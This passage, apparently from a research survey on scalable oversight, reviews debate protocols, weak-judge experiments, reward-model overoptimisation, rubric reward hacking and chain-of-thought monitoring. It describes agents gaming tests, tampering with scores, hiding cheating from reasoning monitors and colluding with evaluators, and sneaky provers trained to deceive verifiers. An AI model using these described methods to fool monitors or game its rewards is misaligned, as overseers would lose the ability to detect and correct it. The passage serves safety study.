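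Bowman and colleagues had found that people with an AI assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did unaided. The results may differ because of the tasks, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that studies have found that the benefits of working with AI depend heavily on the task. The participants' skill may also matter, because in one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) the assistance stopped helping as people became better at the task. Shi and colleagues also tried combining separate human and AI judgements, but on average this did little better than using whichever source was more accurate.

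These findings matter more in a recursive system than in a single review, because developers train the next helper on the assisted verdicts. A mistake that people accept at one level can become part of the advice they receive at the next. Developers therefore need to measure both how often people overrule a helper when it is wrong and how accurate the final verdicts are.

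## Debate before a weaker judge

Shi and colleagues found that people with an AI helper corrected its errors less often. Debate gives the judge a second model that is rewarded for pointing out those errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models of about equal ability to argue before a person, who picks the winner. The method depends on their claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a judge can correctly decide questions that the judge could not have answered alone.

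### How a debate works

1. Both debaters receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gains exactly as much as the loser loses, and training makes each debater better at winning.

Suppose a user asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

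The judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and weather for every destination. The debate follows a single line of argument, but the debaters choose the best reply they have at each step. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it. A short exchange between strong debaters is therefore evidence about the many other exchanges they could have had. Similarly, a novice can tell which of two professionals won a game of Go by counting the score, without understanding the moves.

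Debate is mainly a training method. Once training has made honesty the winning strategy, the agent can answer without a debate. For an agent that takes actions, developers would run a debate about each action during training. People could not judge all these debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to predict human verdicts. They expect this model can be weaker than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

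### What a limited judge can decide in theory

In the theoretical case for debate, a program that runs in polynomial time takes the place of the human judge. The number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Working alone, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If one model supplies a solution, the program can also settle problems in NP, such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check.

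Adding an opponent extends this. The opponent's turns alternate with Alice's, as "there is" and "for every" alternate in Leike and colleagues' analogy with logic. If longer questions get proportionately longer debates, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and counting collections far too large to list.

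Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2^40, which is about 1.1 trillion. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and Bob chooses again. After 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's counts were all correct, she wins whichever halves Bob chose.

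The result assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters always find the best move. Bob has to know the true counts to choose the right half each time, and finding them may take as much work as solving the problem himself. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge applies its rules without error, but human judges may favour what they already believe or lose track of a technical argument.

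Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not produce or sustain it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They call the complexity result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with real models and people.

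"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, three each. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest side won only 74.4%. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, so the judge could always trust the pixels it saw.

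### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on debates between people, many about counterintuitive physics problems. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to cheat and designed rules against them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. Their remedy is to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit.

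Researchers studying debate found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false answer in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, so the judge hears almost the same exchange in both cases.

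Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. The honest debater uses a test that shows the number has prime factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but a debater who could tell which one for any X could factor the number.

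They doubt that this example would fool a real judge, who might learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Their physics examples are more worrying, because they believe they could construct hard-to-spot obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues for that claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument therefore almost certainly rests on at least one false claim, but the debater doesn't know which.

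A judge cannot identify these arguments by length alone, because honest ones can also be long. Two partly completed honest arguments in the study already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. If a 1,000-step argument has a single flaw, a judge has to check 900 randomly chosen steps to have a 90% chance of finding it.

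One response is to make the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a large code change, however, a complete argument would have to document how and why every part works, which gives up much of the advantage of a short debate.

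### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep the debate short without requiring anyone to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
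2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and names a few subclaims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program draws a set of true-or-false answers from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the question. The prover gains points if the estimator's earlier figure was off in the direction it predicted, and loses points if it was off in the other direction.
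5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim as the question.
6. At the lowest level, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the overall argument by saying that exactly one is false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains little because it cannot show where the estimator went wrong.

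A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument by insisting that one of ten true claims must be false. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend too heavily on any small set of claims. Let ε be the largest chance that any single subclaim is answered wrongly. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, however the errors are correlated.

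If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If each has a 1% chance of being false and no two are ever false together, the conclusion is false 10% of the time. With 100 necessary subclaims, ρ is 100. Now suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Arguments that weigh a lot of evidence can therefore be stable, unlike most long proofs.

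Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator if the correct answer has a stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer. They also prove that an honest estimator can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from profiting, using not much more computing power than the prover. This second guarantee does not require stability, so the protocol should not reward false answers, but it will reject some correct ones because their arguments are not stable enough.

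Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If each claim splits into ten subclaims over four levels, an opponent choosing at random would reach a single flaw in one debate out of 10,000. If ρ is 2, a useful training signal requires closer to 2^4, or 16, prover-estimator debates, leaving aside constant factors.

The paper contains no experiments with language models. Its proof uses the correct answers to build a good estimator, so it shows that one exists but not that training would find it. Each extra subclaim per level multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by more than eight, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The result also relies on human judgement at the lowest level, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do if people are systematically wrong. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined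 stability.

### When the debaters have read the story

Experiments have tested a simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange. Most compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. An evaluator that receives only the agent's explanation of what it did is also in this position.

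In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. The researchers made the consultant argue for each answer in turn, so it argued for the wrong one half the time.

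| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judge picked between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap. When people chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

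Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one a model predicted the judge would like best. This improved the judge's accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, which lack the equally persuasive opponent that a liar faces in a debate. The result supports the central claim of debate, at least for this task.

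People also knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. Counting only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and left 65% of the questions. The judges could steer the debate towards what they were unsure about by questioning the debaters, but this did not improve their accuracy.

These debaters knew more than the judge but did not have to be better at reasoning. The verified quotations also mattered, because without them a liar could have invented a different story. An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used the same kind of task with quoted evidence. According to Khan and colleagues, it found no benefit when language models debated, so the quality of the debaters seems to matter as much as the format.

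### When the judge is less capable

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with a judge that was less capable than the debaters, not just less informed. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more useful.

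| Judge | Debaters have an article the judge can't see | Both sides see the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than judging alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate was most useful when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. When the judge had the same text as the debaters, debate helped the two middling judges little or not at all. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so they were equally capable. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from the arguments.

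Giving the judge the article worked better than debate for every model, even the weakest. A developer who can show the evaluator the relevant evidence should therefore try that before using debate.

The researchers also had a debater argue for the answer it believed, which was correct 84% of the time on text questions without an article. Weak judges caught its wrong answers much more often in a debate than in a consultancy, but they accepted its right answers somewhat less often. Adding an opponent therefore lowered the judges' miss rate but raised their false-alarm rate. Because the debater was usually right, the judges' overall accuracy was often no higher than with consultancy and sometimes lower.

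Judges were no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one, and asking them to reason before giving a verdict either had no effect or made them less accurate. Stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and by less than in the experiment with stories. But nobody had trained these debaters to win or the judges to assess debates, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges would improve with such training.

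Later evidence does not settle how much an honest debater can rely on the truth being easier to argue. In Engels and colleagues' debate game, greater general ability helped the judge but not the debaters. This is a good sign for debate, although it suggests that a developer gains more by improving the judge than by limiting the debaters.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is less encouraging. When people were unsure of an answer, language models persuaded them of falsehoods as effectively as of the truth. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only when the person was already confident of the truth. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they don't test debate, but they do suggest that an unsure judge will not recognise a falsehood unaided and that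 the opponent has to refute it.

### Debating what an agent did

Debate could help an evaluator check an agent's work by reducing a large question to a small one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that submits a large change. A second model, the critic, claims that one function returns a wrong value. The agent defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to a shared library, and the agent cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number and doesn't need to understand the whole change.

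Debate works if the critic knows of the flaw and the dispute ends in a fact the judge can check. It is less clear how a debate would settle what the user meant to permit, which is the question the evaluator in auto mode most often got wrong. The judge can quote the user's messages, but the two sides may agree on what the messages say and still disagree about what the user authorised.

*No One Monitor Fits All* tested debate as a way to catch misbehaving agents. It compared five models as monitors, using five strategies on two types of task. In direct monitoring, the evaluator reads what the agent did and judges it. Other strategies used debate or interrogation, in which the evaluator asks questions. In "blind" debate, the judge sees the debaters' arguments but not the agent's record.

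No strategy was best for every model. Direct monitoring was enough for GPT-5, while blind debate raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so GPT-4o must have started at 0.69 or lower, and part of the gain reflects that low starting point.

Averaged over all five models, blind debate did best, even though it gave the judge the least direct evidence. On tasks where agents gamed their scores, the agent's own reasoning could mislead a judge that read it. This fits the tests with excerpts described earlier, which come from *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*

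This seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, whose judges did best when they read the article themselves. The difference may be that people who write articles about science or history have no stake in the verdict, while an agent's record can contain the agent's case for its own actions. Hiding the record removes that influence, but the judge then cannot tell whether a debater has invented something. A program that checks quotations against the agent's logs, like the one Khan and colleagues used for stories, could give some protection against invention without showing the judge the full record.

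### What a small judge gains

Debate seems to help the weakest evaluators least. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than alone, and GPT-4o-mini gained less than GPT-4o. A judge has to follow both arguments, notice when one debater answers the other, and ignore which sounds better. If it cannot, a second debater gives it more chances to misunderstand. GPT-5, a much more capable model, had little need for debate. The method therefore seems most useful for models of intermediate ability, and which models those are will depend on the task.

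Debate also removes most of the savings from using a small model as the judge. A three-round debate requires six arguments from strong models, and Khan and colleagues generated 16 versions of each, or 96 per debate. A developer who trusts the strong model would usually spend less by having it read the agent's record once and give a verdict.

The better reason to use a small judge is that a weak model is easier to trust. It could decide between two strong models that might be capable of deception, and would only have to judge the point they disagree on. The evidence for this arrangement is still limited, because in most of these experiments the researchers told the debaters which side to take, and the models' ordinary training had encouraged them to be honest.

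Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same weights so that neither is stronger. But two copies of a model are likely to miss the same flaws. Debaters from different developers might expose more of each other's mistakes, but the more capable one could win with a false argument that its opponent can't answer. In either case, the judge depends on the debaters opposing each other, since it may have no other way to learn what they have left out.

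## When the agent is trained on the evaluator's verdicts

Most of the error rates so far come from agents that had not been trained against the evaluator checking them. Such training can make an accurate evaluator unreliable. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied a simulated agent that could raise its score by moving the objects that stored the score. They trained a neural network to detect this tampering. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had learned without it, and it never interrupted an agent that had no reason to tamper. They then trained a new agent and penalised it whenever the detector flagged likely tampering. This agent learned to shift the objects a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it.

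Training rewards whatever scores well, including work that the evaluator wrongly approves. Suppose an evaluator gives full marks to one bad answer in a thousand and makes no other mistakes. A developer who tests it on 100 ordinary answers has a 90% chance of seeing no error. But if the agent writes 1,000 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one bad answer got full marks. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because each bad answer that scores well makes the agent more likely to write others like it.

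### How far a score can rise

Overoptimisation means raising an evaluator's score so far that the quality it is meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with models from the GPT-3 family. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used the score from a six-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on labels from that model, then optimised answers to raise the smaller models' scores. True quality rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

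They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the agent writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the agent itself. To measure how far either method had moved the agent from its starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p₀(y)),

where p₀(y) is the chance that the starting policy writes answer *y* and p(y) is the chance after optimisation. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. With *d* as its square root, these formulas fitted the gain in true quality:

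- best-of-n selection: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constant *a* represents the benefit of optimisation and *b* the harm that builds up as *d* grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| Distance *d* | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
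| 3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.7 |

With these constants, the reinforcement learning curve would not peak until *d* was about 8,100. That does not make reinforcement learning safer, because each method has its own constants and reinforcement learning moves the agent much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward-model scores instead of equal distances, the results looked much more alike. The constants here are only for easy arithmetic. Reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-n would mean choosing from about 200 billion answers, while the experiment chose from at most 60,000, which gives a *d* of about 3.2.

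Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. As the researchers increased the models' size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, *b* fell smoothly. If *b* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and *a* stays at 1, the best-of-n peak moves from d = 5 to d = 10 and the greatest gain doubles to 5. But reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

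Surprisingly, a larger agent did not exploit a weak reward model more. Against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter agents reached their best true quality at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between score and true quality. This result is mildly encouraging for weak evaluators, but the comparison covers only two agent sizes. Gao and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to manipulate the evaluator deliberately and that their formulas may fail for agents that can.

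Random error in the scores cannot by itself explain why quality falls. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, about half of any rise in the score is real, so optimisation still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model favours length, and the agent keeps lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping.

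More data allows more optimisation, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that with *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ignoring other constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true quality and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They tested best-of-n selection and a method that reweights existing answers, but did not train an agent.

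The problem remains without a separate reward model. Some methods train an agent directly on people's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula used for reinforcement learning also describes their results.

### Language models as graders

When a task has no single correct answer, developers can have a language model grade the agent against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight. This gives the agent more detailed feedback than a single overall score, but the grader's biases become part of the reward.

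*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. The biases the paper lists include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that contain assurances of their own quality.

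*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes an agent that exploited the last of these. During training, it increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the rubric required. The researchers used keywords to find answers with such claims, then had a model regrade them and quote supporting text for each criterion. The average score of these answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42, which suggests that about half their credit was undeserved, but the figure doesn't cover answers without such claims. At one stage, the original grader gave full marks to all eight answers in 41% of the groups it compared, so the agent couldn't learn from those groups which answers were better.

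### Training against the chain of thought

An evaluator that reads an agent's reasoning can fail in the same way. The main evidence comes from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), whose work OpenAI summarised in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. They studied reasoning models rewarded for passing programming tests. In one experiment, the agent found that it could pass without solving the task, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by causing the tests to be skipped.

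GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the agent's chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. A weak evaluator could therefore do well if the agent stated in its reasoning what it was doing.

The researchers then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the reward, so agents lost reward when their reasoning revealed cheating. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing their intent in the chain of thought, so the evaluator no longer detected the cheating.

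Suppose an agent earns one point for passing the tests and loses one if the evaluator flags it. Cheating openly then earns nothing. Solving the task honestly earns one point, and so does cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning. If the task is too hard for the agent to solve, only silent cheating earns the point. The agent is penalised only for what the evaluator notices, so it can avoid the penalty by changing either its behaviour or its reasoning.

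A falling rate of flags could therefore mean that the agent has stopped cheating or that it has learned to hide it. Because the two are hard to tell apart, Baker and colleagues recommend against strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even though this gives up some improvement in behaviour. The experiments covered one kind of work, so they do not show how much pressure is too much for other agents.

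### Grading the reasoning by accident

Developers can fail to follow this advice by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders in its reinforcement learning had been able to read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. OpenAI found the mistake when it built a system to detect such cases and ran that system on past training. The mistake affected about 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the models' reasoning to graders in 8% of episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

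OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. OpenAI also found no substantial fall in monitorability. In separate experiments, it deliberately applied training pressure to chains of thought and did not see the changes it was looking for. All but one of those experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had.

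OpenAI showed a draft to outside researchers before publishing. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the conclusion. The reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. He had no major objection to the measure of monitorability, which comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*.

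A small effect could still matter in a very large training run. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than almost any study of the problem has used.

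Average results can also hide the loss of rare but important evidence. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in one transcript out of a thousand and training teaches it to stop. Its overall monitorability score would hardly change, but the developer would lose a warning. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed such statements. He added that OpenAI's case would not convince anyone unwilling to trust its undisclosed evidence.

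Outsiders had not been able to detect the mistake. Before the disclosure, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it. Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough, because a new model can learn to write less revealing reasoning from an earlier model's outputs, and training on final answers can change the reasoning that leads to them. The reviewer thinks these effects could well matter more than the accidental grading.

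### Keeping one evaluator out of training

A developer can train the agent with one evaluator and check it with another whose verdicts never affect the reward. Training then doesn't directly reward the agent for exploiting the second evaluator's mistakes. OpenAI follows this principle by keeping its misconduct reviewer out of the training reward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with one grader and checked them with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed. Because the training grader and the panel used the same questions, criteria and weights, any gap between their scores came from how they applied the rubric.

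Changes in the gap between two graders' scores are more informative than its size at any one time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) had the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family score the agent every 20 training steps. Suppose the training grader's average rises from 60 to 70, 80 and 90 over four checks, while the stronger grader's goes from 50 to 58, 60 and 54. The first gap of 10 points may only mean that the stronger grader is stricter. By the last check, the gap is 36 points and the stronger grader's average is falling, so the developer should return to the version from the third check.

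A held-out evaluator can miss an exploit that also fools the training evaluator. Using another developer's model may not prevent this, since leading models from different developers often err on the same cases. Comparing the two evaluators' verdicts also cannot reveal a bad rubric, because an answer that meets incomplete criteria will satisfy both. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the agent does not keep optimising against the same list.

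The held-out evaluator also loses some independence whenever developers act on its results. If they train 20 versions of an agent and release the one with the highest score, this is best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 20, which is mild pressure compared with training. But if they adjust the training whenever the evaluator reports a problem, until it reports none, they may end up with an agent whose misconduct the evaluator cannot detect. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release an agent, which at least avoids training the agent directly to evade the detector. They also warn that a detector may catch tampering early in training and miss it later, so the developer could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

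### Approval for a different action

Decoupled approval deals with an agent that interferes with its feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, if an action raises its own score, for instance by altering the file where the score is stored, the agent learns to repeat that action.

With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate how good the second would be in the current situation. Only that rating changes the policy.

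Suppose the agent can either do its task, which the supervisor values at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor values at 0 but which adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and the task scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent independently draws two actions, each equally likely to be the task or tampering, then carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. The action it carries out is tampering half the time, which adds an average of 5 to the score of whichever action it asks about. The task therefore averages 6 and tampering averages 5, and this one-point difference stays the same however large the bonus is.

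Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which the agent had to collect apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's score, and the agent could push the blocks. These are the results for their main comparison:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with the tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
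| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Score that tampering cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

Using approval alone accounted for much of the improvement. The supervisor judged the overall value of each action, and the agent maximised that immediate judgement, so it gained nothing by going out of its way to create a later chance to tamper. The agent still tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could not benefit from tampering. A second version of the method, based on a different learning algorithm, did worse, tampering in 12% of episodes.

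The mathematical guarantee holds only if tampering raises the scores of all actions equally. An agent that persuades its evaluator that deleting files is good practice breaks this condition, because the persuasion raises the score for deleting files but not for other actions. Uesato and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many real settings, though they suspect the method could still work when the condition holds only approximately.

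Decoupled approval also assumes that the supervisor judges accurately. The agent can still learn to exploit the supervisor's ordinary mistakes without tampering. The supervisor has to predict the consequences of actions that never happen, which could be hard for a long software task. In the experiments, a network trained on the true scores supplied the approval, so the results do not show how well people or language models would judge actions.

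### Training a small verifier against a deceiver

Developers can also keep improving the evaluator as the agent learns, most simply by collecting new judgements on the agent's latest outputs and retraining the reward model. If they do this over *k* equal stages, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of *b*·*d*·log *k*. With *b* = 0.1, *d* = 5 and four stages, the predicted gain rises from 4.2 to 4.9. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula's assumption that *a* and *b* stay the same at every stage.

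Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, went further and trained a model to produce the mistakes that the evaluator was most likely to miss. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. Each round had two stages:

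1. The researchers trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

The sneaky solutions then became training examples for the next verifier. Over several rounds, the prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The researchers also trained new attackers separately, for up to 8,000 steps. After the first round, none of these attackers beat a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's training compute, but a verifier a tenth of that size remained beatable for several more rounds.

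A verifier as large as the prover did worse than some much smaller ones. The large verifier didn't become more robust in later rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. The method worked best with verifiers between these sizes, though the researchers can't rule out that the largest and smallest would have worked with different training settings.

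The training also made the helpful solutions easier for people to check. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately as the rounds went on. A prover trained only to get the right answer became more accurate but eventually wrote solutions that were largely unintelligible. The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model, but making its solutions easy to check left it less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness.

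The method also produces a sneaky prover that is skilled at deception. Contractors became worse at spotting its errors over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. The solutions were also the prover's chain of thought, so the training put direct pressure on its reasoning, which Baker and colleagues advise against. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage a model to hide its intent. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable proof.

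To apply the method to agents, a developer would need to know which solutions are right. A program can check a solution to a mathematics problem against a known answer, but a request such as "clean up old branches" has no such answer. The developer would need reliable labels for which deletions the user had authorised, a judgement the evaluator in auto mode often got wrong. The researchers hope that skills learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other work, but they trained on only one kind of problem and did not test this.

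## Collusion between agent and evaluator

In collusion, the evaluator recognises that an agent's action would harm the people the evaluator works for, and helps the agent get away with it. This differs from exploiting the evaluator's mistakes, which an agent can also learn to do in training.

To a developer who sees only the evaluator's approval, collusion can look the same as a shared blind spot or unintended leniency. Suppose an agent deletes a company's only backup and the evaluator approves. Both models may have missed that there was no other copy. The evaluator may have been able to recognise the danger but judged it too leniently, without aiming to protect anyone. Or it may have recognised what the agent was doing and approved it to help the agent succeed.

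Repeating the review under different conditions helps to distinguish these explanations. If the evaluator rejects the deletion once it learns that no other copy exists, it probably lacked knowledge. If it rejects the deletion when the developer presents it in a new conversation, the format probably caused the earlier approval, as in self-attribution bias. Khullar and colleagues think that bias is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion, but note that the consequences are similar. Collusion is harder to establish by testing, because a colluding evaluator could recognise the test and answer honestly until its verdict has real consequences.

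### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

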